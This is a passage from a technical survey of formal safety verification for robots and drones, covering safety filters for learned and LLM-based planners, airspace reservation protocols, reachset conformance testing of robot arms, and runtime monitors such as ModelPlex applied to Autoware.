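Ghosh and colleagues also verify a program in which robots share a list of delivery points. A robot without a task picks a point from the list, plans a path to it and compares the path with those of all the other robots. If the path is clear, the robot claims the task and publishes its path. Only one robot can do this in each round, so two robots cannot claim the same delivery.

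The safety requirement is that no two robots come closer than a distance ε. The proof uses two more distances. Published paths must be more than ρ apart, and each robot must stay within β of its own path. Two robots are then always more than ρ − 2β apart, so the requirement holds if

2β + ε ≤ ρ.

For example, if robots must stay 0.5 metres apart and can each stray up to 0.2 metres from their paths, the paths must be more than 0.9 metres apart.

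Checking the program took about 31 seconds for ten robots and a list of four tasks. The check assumes that the function for comparing paths works correctly. Ghosh and colleagues specify what that function must do but do not verify its code.

In the motion check, the drone's reachable set stayed within β of its path, but the race car's did not. The path had a corner, and the car cannot turn on the spot. It may have to reverse to get round, which takes it too far from the path. The proof therefore applies to a group of drones but not to a group that includes this car.

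In Hsieh's fence example, the car passed the motion check and the drone failed. A fence mainly tests how far a vehicle overshoots, while a path with a corner tests how tightly it can turn. A vehicle that satisfies one controller assumption may fail another, so each program needs its own check.

An engineer could increase β for the car, but ρ would have to grow by twice as much, and more deliveries would have to wait for a clear path. Planning paths with gentler curves would avoid this. CyPhyHouse lets users change the path planner without changing the program, so the proof of the program would still apply, but the car would need a new reachability check on the new paths.

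### Replacing the program with a learned planner

Z3 can handle LineForm because each step is an average and a copy. If a large neural network chose the targets instead, turning the network into a formula would be far harder, and every retraining would require a new proof. However, the motion half of the proof depends only on the condition that the target satisfies (Aux in the general method, F(tgtᵢ) here), not on how the program chooses the target.

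A short piece of code can check that condition before it sends each command:

- If the planner's command satisfies Aux, send it.
- Otherwise, send a fallback command that satisfies Aux.

The engineer proves the program step for this code, and the proof holds whatever the planner outputs. In LineForm, a drone can fall back on its previous target, which was already inside the fence. The same fallback works if the planner crashes or takes longer than a round to respond.

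Finding a fallback can be much harder for other robots, because one must exist in every state that satisfies the invariant, and stopping is not always safe for a robot that needs room to brake. The check also cannot make a bad planner useful. If a network always proposes targets outside the fence, the drones will stay inside it but never form a line.

Engineers call this arrangement a safety filter. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter consists of a monitor that evaluates each command and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the same filter can supervise a conventional planner, a learned policy or a human operator without changing them.

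#### Filters that compute safe states in advance

Some filters use reachability to compute in advance a value for each state, which is positive where the robot can still avoid a collision. The robot follows the planner while the value is well above zero, and a safety controller takes over near zero. When these values are computed on a grid, the number of cells grows in the same way as it does for maps. *Physical AI* warns that approximations can avoid this growth but may weaken the guarantee.

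*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares such a filter with a simpler one on a robot arm that follows a learned policy. The simpler filter, which reacts to the arm's distance from an obstacle, began to correct the motion only about 0.1 seconds before the closest approach. The reachability filter began 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before it, and the arm spent less of its path next to the obstacle and moved less jerkily. The arm did not collide in any run with either filter, so the experiment shows that the reachability filter avoids obstacles more smoothly, but not that it is safer.

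How a filter intervenes also affects whether the robot completes its task. A diffusion policy learns from examples to generate a sequence of movements. If a filter pushes the robot off the planned path, the policy may face situations unlike those in its training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) therefore has the robot brake along the planned path and uses reachable sets to verify that this is safe. It reports up to 68% better task success than with filters that react by changing the path.

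#### Filters that compute a new set for each command

Other systems compute a reachable set for each proposed command while the robot is running. This takes more computing time than checking a fixed predicate, but it can account for the robot's exact state and for obstacles nobody knew about beforehand.

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, apply this to a large language model that proposes a sequence of robot commands from written instructions. When an obstacle is near, the filter computes a zonotope for each time step and checks whether any of them touches the obstacle. If one does, the filter adjusts the commands step by step to move the zonotopes away. If it cannot find a safe plan within one time step, the robot returns to its previous safe plan.

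The reachable sets come from recorded runs instead of equations. They include an allowance for states between the recorded ones. This allowance depends on how densely the data cover the possible states and how sharply the robot's response can change between states. Hafez and colleagues estimate both from the same data and assume the data are sufficient to bound them. They also assume that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it can always stop within a known number of steps.

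*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a four-legged robot with a camera and a small car without one. A model that interprets images describes the scene from the robot's camera, and software turns the description into obstacles and a safe corridor on the floor. A language model then proposes one of five actions, such as "proceed" or "hold", but cannot set a speed or steering angle.

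Before either robot receives a command to move, the filter computes where that robot could go over the next 1.5 seconds. This reachable set must avoid all obstacles, stay inside the corridor and not overlap with the other robot's set. The car relies on what the other robot sees, but the filter checks the car's commands against the car's own position and possible movements. The robots ignore any command that has passed its expiry time.

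In laboratory tests lasting 65 seconds in total, the filter checked nine possible paths in each of 1,953 cycles, or 17,577 paths. The scenarios included a person walking into the robots' workspace. Dwedar and colleagues caution that their precautions are not a formal safety certification and do not guarantee safe behaviour outside the tested conditions.

Several parts of the system are weaker than the guard-reachset pairs in Hsieh's proofs. The filter computes reachable sets only every 0.1 seconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 10 centimetres in that time, so the safety margin around obstacles has to allow for that motion. When a command fails the check, the system sends "hold", "replan" or "stop" without first computing whether the robot has room to stop.

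A learned image model detects the obstacles. Dwedar and colleagues enlarge each detected obstacle to allow for errors in its position, with a larger margin when the model is less confident. But if the model fails to detect a chair, there is nothing to enlarge, and the filter can approve a command that sends the car into the chair even if the reachable set is correct.

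## Drones reserving blocks of airspace

The filter for the four-legged robot and the car looked only 1.5 seconds ahead. Drones that cross a city have to settle much earlier which of them may be where, and one way to do this is to reserve airspace. An operation volume is a list of regions, each with the time from which it applies:

C = (R₁, τ₁), (R₂, τ₂), …, (Rₖ, τₖ).

An aircraft that holds this volume must be in R₁ from τ₁ until τ₂, in R₂ from τ₂ until τ₃, and so on. It must stay in the last region Rₖ from τₖ onwards, because a landed drone still takes up space.

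The idea of reserving blocks of airspace, called operation volumes, comes from a concept for drone traffic by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In *SkyTrakx*, Hsieh, Sibai and colleagues (2020) defined these volumes mathematically and built a toolkit for simulating and verifying traffic rules that use them. In his dissertation, Hsieh treats this work as another example of an environment model. The program is the software that negotiates the volumes, and the environment includes the aircraft's motion. The assumption that each aircraft is inside its volume links the two.

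### Request, reply and release

A central program, the airspace manager, keeps a record of the volume that each aircraft holds. Three kinds of message change or report this record:

- **Request:** an aircraft sends the volume it wants. The manager adds it to that aircraft's record only if it overlaps no other aircraft's record.
- **Reply:** the manager sends back the aircraft's record, whether or not it has added anything. If the record contains the whole plan, the aircraft sets off. Otherwise it has to plan again.
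- **Release:** an aircraft that has reached its last region gives up everything else it holds, and the manager deletes that part from the record.

The manager compares two volumes by splitting their time intervals until both are divided at the same times, then checking the regions in each interval. It adds and deletes parts the same way, so the result is always another operation volume.

If two volumes are disjoint and each aircraft stays inside its own, the aircraft can never be at the same point at the same time. To keep the aircraft at least a distance s apart, each volume must grow by s/2 in every direction before the check for overlap, and s must allow for the size of the aircraft.

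### Two drones at a crossing

Suppose drone A flies east and drone B flies north, both at 10 m/s and at the same height. Their paths cross at the origin, which A should reach after 12 seconds and B after 14. Each may run up to half a second early or late. A's corridor extends 4 metres to either side of its path, and so does B's. Along their paths, they reserve these ranges in metres:

| Time | Drone A, west to east | Drone B, south to north |
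|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 s | −125 to −5 | −145 to −5 |
| 11 to 13 s | −15 to 15 | −145 to −5 |
| 13 to 15 s | 5 to 125 | −15 to 15 |
| From 15 s | 5 to 125 | 5 to 125 |

The regions do not overlap in any row. Between 11 and 13 seconds, for example, A may be at the crossing, but B must be at least 5 metres south of the centre, outside A's corridor. The manager therefore approves both volumes.

Suppose A takes off 2 seconds late. At 11 seconds it is still 30 metres west of the crossing, but it would have to be within 15 metres to be inside its reserved volume. At 14 seconds both drones are at the crossing and collide. The two reservations still do not overlap, but A is outside its own.

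### What the time stamps add

The earlier guard-reachset pairs contain every place a robot can reach during a round, but do not record when it can be there. With sets like these, each drone's set would be its whole corridor, and because A's and B's corridors cross, the manager would have to hold one drone back until the other had finished. Including the clock in the predicate lets the two drones use the same space two seconds apart.

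The proof depends on Hsieh's assumption that every aircraft can read a common clock. If A's clock could be wrong by 0.1 seconds, its regions would need an extra metre at each end, because A travels a metre in that time.

### From reachable sets to volumes

In the crossing example, the half-second tolerance was given. For a real aircraft, reachable sets show how much room it needs. Hsieh and colleagues computed them with DryVR, the tool that learns from simulated runs, so the guarantee that an aircraft will stay inside its volume is statistical.

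The first step is to project each set onto position. A quadrotor's state includes its velocity and orientation, but a reservation only concerns x, y and z, so the engineer drops the other variables. For the fixed-wing aircraft ROSplane, the positions also have to be converted to the manager's coordinates. Each projected set then receives the time interval for which the tool computed it. If X₀ is the set of starting states, X₁ the set reachable between τ₀ and τ₁, π the projection and W the whole airspace, Hsieh writes

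(−∞, π(X₀)), (τ₀, π(X₁)), (τ₁, W).

An aircraft that is in π(X₀) before τ₀ will be in π(X₁) from τ₀ to τ₁. After τ₁ it could be anywhere, as it could when the guard of a guard-reachset pair is false. An engineer then combines the sets for successive intervals into one volume.

Projection also drops the velocity from the starting condition. If the tool computed X₁ only for drones that start from a hover, that condition therefore needs a speed limit, as with the cart.

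The last step is to merge regions. If a drone is between 0 and 1 metre along its path in the first second and between 0.5 and 3 metres in the next, a single region from 0 to 3 metres is valid for both seconds. A merged region is simpler to check but blocks more airspace.

A fixed-wing aircraft needs a different kind of volume from a quadrotor because it cannot stop and hover. *SkyTrakx with ROSplane* (Ni, 2021) added such an aircraft to the toolkit, with manoeuvres for loitering and descending. In one simulated landing, the plane circles in a reserved region until a group of quadrotors has crossed the runway, and then descends. Its altitude varies slightly while it circles, so the region needs spare height. Hsieh reports that the main difficulty was cutting the simulated flights into segments that each contained only one manoeuvre, which requires knowledge of the particular aircraft.

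### What the machine proved and what people proved

The safety proof has two parts. The first is a proof that the volumes in the manager's record are always disjoint. A request adds a volume only after the overlap check, a reply doesn't change the record, and a release only makes a volume smaller. Hsieh and colleagues proved this part automatically with Dione, a proof assistant for communicating programs, which relies on the solver Z3.

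The other part is that each aircraft's copy of its volume is never larger than the manager's record of it. If it were, the aircraft could fly into space that the manager had given to another aircraft. Dione does not support continuous time, so this part was proved by hand.

When messages arrive instantly, the proof is short because the aircraft shrinks its own copy before the manager shrinks the record. Delays make the proof harder. Suppose an aircraft releases part of its volume while an older reply that still includes that part is on its way. The manager processes the release and gives the space to another aircraft. The first aircraft then receives the old reply and restores its claim, so both aircraft claim the same space.

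The protocol rules this out as long as messages from one aircraft arrive in the order it sent them. The manager replies only to requests, and an aircraft sends its next request only after sending its release. The manager must therefore have received the release by the time it answers that request, so the reply cannot contain the old volume. The argument does not depend on how long messages take to arrive. Hsieh leaves out one step, an induction showing that the program sends its messages in this sequence.

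A manager that refused every request would also be safe, so Hsieh and colleagues proved by hand that aircraft make progress, assuming that no aircraft plans to pass through another's final region. Under this assumption, an aircraft can postpone its plan until all the others have reached their final regions, so the manager will find no overlap. However, the proof compares the plan only with the reservations recorded at one moment. If other aircraft keep reserving space before the request arrives, the aircraft has to try again, and the proof sets no limit on the number of attempts.

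### Large volumes and small ones

Hsieh and colleagues used simulations to compare two ways of choosing volumes. The conservative strategy reserves large boxes for long periods, while the aggressive one reserves smaller boxes for shorter periods. They ran each scenario three times with quadrotors and averaged the results. In the corridor scenario, two groups of drones have to pass through a narrow gap from opposite sides. In the loop scenario, all the drones follow the same closed route. The load is the number of boxes that the manager checks per second.

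| Scenario | Drones | Conservative (s) | Aggressive (s) | Times faster | Times the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | 39.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Corridor | 10 | 95.5 | 41.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Loop | 4 | 184.9 | 70.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Loop | 10 | 485.6 | 169.3 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| City block | 2 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

(The dissertation prints the corridor's load ratios in the wrong rows. These follow from its measured rates.)

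Hsieh and colleagues summarise the aggressive strategy as 1.5 to 3 times faster than the conservative one, with 2 to 5 times the load, but the smallest gain was 1.29 times, for two drones in the corridor. In the loop, each additional drone added about 49 seconds under the conservative strategy, which suggests that the drones were more or less taking turns. Each added only about 16 seconds under the aggressive strategy, because drones could follow one another round the route.

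The aggressive strategy's extra load looks smaller over a whole run than it does per second. With ten drones in the loop, the manager checked about 18 boxes per second under the conservative strategy and 91 under the aggressive one. But the aggressive run ended much sooner, so the total number of boxes checked rose only from about 8,900 to 15,400.

Ten simulated drones are few compared with the traffic over a city. The load seemed to grow linearly with the number of drones, although the number of pairs to compare grows quadratically. The experiments measured time and load but not how often drones left their reserved volumes. A small delay is more likely to take a drone out of a small volume than a large one.

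### When an aircraft leaves its volume

Each moving aircraft checks its position and the time against its reserved volume and reports a violation if it is outside. In the crossing example, A reports a violation at 11 seconds, three seconds before the collision. A coarser volume would delay the warning. If A had reserved the whole region from −125 to 15 metres until 13 seconds, it would have reported nothing until one second before the collision.

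Hsieh suggests that a reachable set computed in flight could give an earlier warning. At 5 seconds, the late drone is at −90 metres, still well inside its first region. To be within 15 metres of the crossing at 11 seconds, it would have to average 12.5 m/s. If its top speed is 12 m/s, it is already certain to violate its reservation.

The protocol has no step after the report. Hsieh mentions recovery manoeuvres and emergency landing as possibilities but leaves them out, and the manager handles only requests, replies and releases. In the example, B would continue to the crossing as its volume allows.

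Recovery is hard to add because one violation can cause others. At 11 seconds, B is 30 metres south of the crossing and could stop short of A's corridor by braking at about 2 m/s². But B's volume requires it to be north of the crossing from 15 seconds onwards, so stopping would be another violation and could endanger a drone behind it. Violations that nobody can avoid, such as those after a hardware failure, need new ideas. Hsieh suggests combining volumes with failure prediction, human operators, warnings to nearby aircraft, or short-range collision avoidance like that on airliners.

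### People and aircraft that reserve nothing

A person walking across a landing site has no volume, and neither in effect does a drone that has left its own. If all we know is where something was and its top speed v, then t seconds later it is at most vt away, whichever way it turned in between:

|p(t) − p(0)| ≤ vt.

A person who walks at up to 1.6 m/s covers at most 0.8 metres in half a second. The worst-case set is a disc with that radius, plus the size of the person and any error in the measured position. It needs no model of what the person intends to do, but it grows quickly:

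| Time since last seen | Radius, person at 1.6 m/s | Area of the disc | Radius, drone at 19 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 2 m² | 9.5 m |
| 2 s | 3.2 m | 32 m² | 38 m |
| 10 s | 16 m | 804 m² | 190 m |
| 60 s | 96 m | 29,000 m² | 1,140 m |

Doubling the time makes the area four times as large. If the drone can also climb and descend, the set is a ball, and doubling the time makes its volume eight times as large.

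The discs can go into an operation volume if each has the radius it reaches by the end of its time interval. For the interval from 0.5 to 1 second, that is 1.6 metres rather than 0.8. The manager or a nearby drone can then check them for overlaps as usual. Each new sighting shrinks the disc back to its starting size, so frequent sightings keep the current set small. But a drone that needs two seconds to stop must still leave room for a disc of radius 3.2 metres, however often it sees the person.

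The reachable set is guaranteed to contain a person only if they stay within the assumed speed limit. Somebody running at 5 m/s covers 2.5 metres in half a second and ends up far outside the disc calculated for a walker.

### Drone-traffic rules in Europe and the United States

European law already requires a check much like the manager's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) applies in "U-space" airspace, zones where drones may fly only with the support of digital traffic services. Before each flight, the operator sends a request to a certified service provider, which accepts it if the flight is "free of intersection in space and time" with the other authorised flights. Special operations have priority, and otherwise the earliest request does.

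With each authorisation, the provider states how far the drone may deviate from its plan. The SkyTrakx argument applies only if the volumes the provider compares include these deviations, just as the delivery robots' paths had to leave room for straying.

The regulation goes further than SkyTrakx in handling deviations. Operators must have contingency measures ready and must request a new authorisation if they cannot keep within the limits. Member states can also require a monitoring service, which alerts the operator, other operators nearby and air traffic control when a drone breaks its limits. Several providers may serve the same airspace, and the regulation requires them to arrange how to resolve conflicting requests. Hsieh leaves a multi-manager protocol to future work.

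Some small drones are exempt, including privately built ones that weigh less than 250 grams and fly slower than 19 m/s, if they fly in the lowest-risk category. These drones may not have a reservation, but their speed limit gives the worst-case radii in the last column of the table. If the limit refers to speed through the air, the wind speed must be added to it.

The United States has proposed similar services but had not brought them into force by early December 2026. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes a new class of certified data providers for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. These providers would look for potential collisions between planned flights and monitor whether drones keep to their plans. Operators that met the same requirements could also do this themselves. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3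 December that the final rule was still under White House review and due by 7 December. A senior transport official had said that the published proposal was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

The proposal also covers crewed aircraft that reserve nothing. In a January 2026 notice, the FAA explains that drones would generally have right of way over crewed aircraft, except those that broadcast their position. This rule would not make the worst-case set any smaller, because a pilot may not have seen the drone. After ten seconds, a light aircraft at 50 m/s can still be anywhere within 500 metres of its last known position.

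## Robot arms and a self-driving car checked against the real machine

A safety proof about a model applies to a real robot only if the robot moves as the model allows. An engineer can test this before the robot goes into service by comparing the model with recorded runs, and can test it again while the robot is working.

The usual standard for recorded runs is reachset conformance, which requires the model's reachable outputs at each moment to contain every measurement of the real machine at that moment.

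### Fitting an error bound to recordings

Suppose a model predicts that a robot arm's hand will stop 0.50 metres from its base. In three test runs it stops at 0.53, 0.45 and 0.54 metres, so the deviations are 0.03, −0.05 and 0.04. The smallest error bound that covers all three is 0.05. With this bound, the model allows any stopping point from 0.45 to 0.55 metres, so a glass panel at 0.56 metres seems safe.

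In a fourth run, without the panel, the hand stops at 0.57 metres. The deviation of 0.07 refutes the model. Widening the bound to 0.07 makes the model conformant again, but the safety proof fails because the reachable set includes the panel.

Passing the test shows that none of the recorded runs touched the panel. To conclude the same about future runs, we must assume that their deviations will be no larger than the recorded ones. Three runs are weak evidence for this, even if the arm, its load and its commands stay the same. If the deviations are independent draws from one distribution, the fourth has a one in four chance of being the largest. A heavier load or a faster command could also cause an error that did not occur in any earlier run.

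*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines conformance over all admissible starting states and input sequences. A finite number of recordings can therefore disprove conformance but not prove it.

Reachset conformance is also weaker than the simulation relation that extended the geofence proof to a more realistic vehicle. If the deviation jumps from 0.05 to −0.05 metres within a millisecond, the reachable sets contain both measurements, even when no single run of the model could make that jump. Reachset conformance is therefore enough for a geofence, which restricts one position at a time, but not for a limit on how far the hand may move in a millisecond.

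### A robot arm hitting a board

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) applies this standard to two robot arms that press on a wooden board and then lift off. Each arm has three joints and moves in a vertical plane. One can reach 76 cm and the other 104 cm.

Their model has two modes, free motion and contact. It switches to contact when the hand reaches the height of the board and back when the hand leaves it. In both modes, the arm's controller makes the hand behave like a mass on a damped spring. In contact mode, the board acts as a second, much stiffer spring. Its fitted stiffness for the smaller arm was about 36,500 newtons per metre, so pressing one millimetre deeper adds about 36 newtons.

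No choice of masses and springs reproduces the recordings exactly, so Tang and Althoff add three kinds of uncertainty:

- a disturbance that acts on the motion in each mode
- a measurement error in each mode
- an error in the state just after each switch between modes

The size of the sets depends on whether the model treats uncertainty as measurement error or as a disturbance. If the hand is off by 5 cm after one second and 10 cm after two, the bound on measurement error would have to be 10 cm throughout to cover both readings. A disturbance of 5 cm per second also covers both and keeps the earlier sets narrower.

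#### Making the uncertainty as small as possible

Tang and Althoff represent each kind of uncertainty as a zonotope. The directions of its generators are fixed, but its centre and the lengths of the generators can change. They can then write the requirement that the reachable sets contain every measurement as linear inequalities. Linear programming finds the centres and lengths that satisfy these inequalities and make the reachable sets as small as possible.

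An outer search adjusts the masses, springs and switching heights, then repeats the calculation. To avoid following every possible switch, the method runs the model without uncertainty, cuts each recording where that model changes mode, and fits the two modes separately.

To speed up computation, the inequalities use sets slightly smaller than the model's true reachable sets. This is sound here because any measurement inside the smaller set is also inside the true one. A safety proof could not use smaller sets, because it might miss a dangerous state.

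#### Results at tested and untested speeds

The arms hit the board at seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s, five times at each speed. Each recording lasted two seconds and contained 2,000 measurements. Tang and Althoff fitted a model of the smaller arm to the ten recordings at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. With the masses and springs already chosen, finding the uncertainty took about 4 or 13 minutes, depending on how they wrote the inequalities.

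The model's sets contained every measurement at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s, although the fit had not used those recordings. They did not contain the measurements at 0.25 m/s, because the harder impact tilted the arm's mounting, which the model treats as fixed. The arms are designed for impacts of up to 0.2 m/s, and faster ones can produce forces above 300 newtons and damage the arms.

Adding one recording at 0.25 m/s to the fit was enough to enclose all the measurements at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s, but it widened the allowance for error in the contact force from about ±154 to ±240 newtons. A wider allowance makes it harder to prove that the force stays below a limit such as 300 newtons.

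An engineer can also choose which output the model describes most tightly. Doubling the weight on force in the optimisation narrowed the force range and widened the ranges of the other outputs. Tang and Althoff suggest checking force with one model and position with another, similar to joining several guard-reachset pairs with "and".

Tang and Althoff also added a single recording of the larger arm at 0.2 m/s to the original ten, to get one model for both arms. This model's set enclosed most of the measurements. But at 0.1 m/s, the larger arm's height was outside the set by less than 0.2 mm for 0.05 seconds, which refutes the model by the strict definition. They say that more recordings or a slightly larger set would fix this.

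The experiments therefore support using the model between the tested speeds, on that board and with those arms. The failure at 0.25 m/s shows that a new physical effect can appear just outside the tested range.

#### Later work on conformance and contact

*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces reachset conformance to work by Althoff and Dolan in 2012. It also lists two extensions from 2025, one to nonlinear models and one to larger data sets.

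Other recent methods for contact start from a known model rather than recordings. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) replaces the abrupt change at contact with a smooth approximation and computes sets meant to contain the motion of the original model. It assumes that speeds are low enough to ignore, so it suits slow pushing better than the impacts in Tang and Althoff's tests.

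*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a safety filter for robots that switch modes. When a planned action would lead to an unsafe state, the filter can change the mode as well as the motor command. The tests included a real four-legged robot.

### Stopping distances proved in logic

The floor may be wet today even if it was dry in the recordings made before deployment. A program called a runtime monitor can check the model's assumptions while the robot moves. One well-developed kind of monitor starts from a hand-written model that somebody has already proved safe.

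Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, wrote such models for wheeled robots. Let v be the robot's speed, A its greatest acceleration, b its braking rate and ε the longest time between two decisions. The robot may accelerate only if its distance from a stationary obstacle is more than

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(Aε²/2 + εv).

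The first term is the braking distance at the current speed. The robot may also accelerate for up to ε seconds before it can react, which takes it another Aε²/2 + εv metres. The higher speed then increases the braking distance by A/b times that amount. For a robot moving at 1 m/s with A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 seconds, the limit is 0.5 + 2 × 0.05125, or about 0.60 metres.

An obstacle that moves at up to V m/s can approach while the robot reacts and brakes, which adds Vv/b + (A/b + 1)·εV to the distance the robot needs. With V = 1 m/s, the same robot needs 1.70 metres. (This figure comes from the paper's formula because its table for moving obstacles repeats the distances for stationary ones.) If the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, the highest safe speed falls from 1.48 m/s for a stationary obstacle to 0.77 m/s for a moving one.

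Even then, someone can walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove "passive safety", meaning that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. They also prove a stronger property, that the robot leaves obstacles enough room to brake.

These proofs hold for every positive value of A, b and ε, and for any number of decisions. The theorem prover KeYmaera carried out 85% of the steps automatically, but people had to supply the crucial invariants.

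### From a model to a monitor

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, turns a proved model into a monitor that checks whether the model allows the change from one measurement to the next.

Suppose the robot holds a constant acceleration a for a time t of at most ε. If p and v are its position and speed before, the values afterwards are

v⁺ = v + at and p⁺ = p + vt + at²/2.

The monitor has to decide whether a suitable t exists. If a is not zero, the first equation gives t = (v⁺ − v)/a. Substituting this into the second removes t:

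0 ≤ (v⁺ − v)/a ≤ ε and p⁺ − p = (v⁺² − v²)/(2a).

With the condition v⁺ ≥ 0, these formulas need only simple arithmetic, so a robot can evaluate them in every cycle. ModelPlex derives the formulas by proof, so any pair of measurements that passes represents a move the model allows. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that most of the proof happens in advance. Checking the measured values at run time completes it, so the robot does not have to compute reachable sets as it drives.

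Suppose the robot above starts braking from 1 m/s, but a wet floor halves its braking rate to 0.5 m/s². After 0.05 seconds its speed is 0.975 m/s and it has travelled 4.9 cm. According to the formula, a robot braking at 1 m/s² would have travelled only 2.5 cm when it reached that speed. The measurements do not fit the model, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Sensor noise would also break the exact equality, so a practical monitor needs tolerances. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

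*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that ModelPlex can produce two kinds of monitor. A model monitor compares the observed motion with the whole model, as above. A controller monitor checks only the program's decision. In Mitsch and colleagues' example, the robot may brake, stay stopped, or, if the distance condition allows it, choose an acceleration between −b and A. The monitor also checks that the obstacle's measured speed is at most V.

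### What a robot can still do safely after an alarm

When a controller monitor checks a command before the motors receive it, the robot is still in a state that the proof covers. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s, 0.55 metres from a wall, and its planner commands it to accelerate. The monitor rejects the command because accelerating requires 0.60 metres. Braking requires only 0.50 metres, so the robot can still stop safely. Checking a learned planner's target before sending it to a drone provides the same kind of protection.

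A model monitor detects a mismatch only after it has happened. On the wet floor, a robot that starts braking 0.60 metres from a wall needs a metre to stop. The alarm comes within 0.05 seconds, but the robot still hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues propose stopping as the fail-safe action, which works only if the robot can brake to a stop in the remaining distance.

An engineer can prepare for wet floors by proving the model safe with b = 0.5 m/s². The robot must then keep about 1.15 metres from the wall instead of 0.60, so that it can stop in time on the wet floor. A person who runs faster than V causes a similar problem, because they may reach the robot before it has stopped. An aircraft may be unable to stop, and the SkyTrakx drones had no proven recovery after leaving their reserved airspace.

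### Autoware's path-following controller

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the same approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system for real cars. Its path-following controller receives a planned path as a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The controller repeatedly picks a waypoint ahead, steers along a circular arc towards it, and adjusts the acceleration to match the planned speed.

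Ishii adapted a ground-robot model by Bohrer and colleagues from 2019. It describes the waypoint as seen from the car, x metres ahead and y metres to the left. If the car drives at speed v along an arc of curvature k, with acceleration a, then

dx/dt = v(ky − 1), dy/dt = −vkx, dv/dt = a.

When the car drives straight, k is zero and the waypoint approaches at speed v. Describing positions in the car's frame of reference removes the sines and cosines that would make the proof difficult in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera.

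The model also leaves out Autoware's formulas for steering and acceleration. It allows any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions, so it covers many controllers at once. The condition on curvature is

|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε and |k|ε ≤ 1,

where ε is now the tolerance on position. Suppose the waypoint is 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, and ε is 0.2 metres. The car may then follow an arc with a radius of about 42 to 63 metres. Driving straight on gives |0 − 1| = 1, which is too large.

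#### What Ishii proved

Ishii proved two properties in KeYmaera X. The first is a safety property: the car stays close to an arc leading to the waypoint, and its speed is within the planned range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The second is that if the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of allowed accelerations takes it there at a suitable speed. Neither property concerns other cars or pedestrians, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

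A simulation relation links the simplified model to a fuller one that includes the car's heading and treats Autoware's control functions as black boxes. The relation holds if the starting state and all later commands satisfy the simplified model's conditions, so the monitor checks those conditions, including the distance needed to reach the right speed and an acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s².

#### Results from recorded simulations

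Ishii recorded Autoware driving 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in two simulators, a simple one and AWSIM, which uses a physics engine. No real car took part, and the monitor did not intervene in any run. A script divided the recordings into overlapping windows. Each window starts at one position of the car and ends when the car reaches or passes the first waypoint it was aiming for.

The simple simulator gave about 2,700 windows and AWSIM about 2,000. The table shows the percentage of windows in each group. A window counts as "reached" only if both position and speed are within the tolerances.

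| Simulator | Tolerances | Unsuitable start | All conditions met, reached | Violation, reached | Violation, not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.4% | 83.9% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Simple | 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.5% | 63.9% | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| Simple | 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | 9.5% | 70.4% | 3.0% | 17.2% |
| AWSIM | 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 11.2% | 77.3% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| AWSIM | 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 12.7% | 43.7% | 3.8% | 39.8% |
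| AWSIM | 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | 11.2% | 66.5% | 2.8% | 19.5% |

With a position tolerance of 0.2 metres and a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s, commands violated the conditions in 6.8% of windows in the simple simulator and 11.5% in AWSIM. Some accelerations reached 2.5 m/s², well above the limit. A tighter position tolerance led to violations of the curvature condition, and a tighter speed tolerance led to violations of the acceleration and distance conditions.

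The car never missed its waypoint in a window that met all the conditions. Ishii takes this as evidence that the monitor's verdicts are sound. The evidence is experimental, because the second theorem guarantees that a suitable sequence of accelerations exists but not that Autoware will choose one.

The monitor also does not directly test whether the car moves as the differential equations predict. This matters more in AWSIM, whose vehicle physics are more detailed than the model's. The percentages leave out 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recordings because planning or control failed.

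Ishii says the monitor is fast enough to run while a car drives, but leaves using it for safety enforcement to future work. The car would also need a safe way to respond to a violation, and braking hard in traffic may be unsafe.

### Hand-written models and computed sets compared

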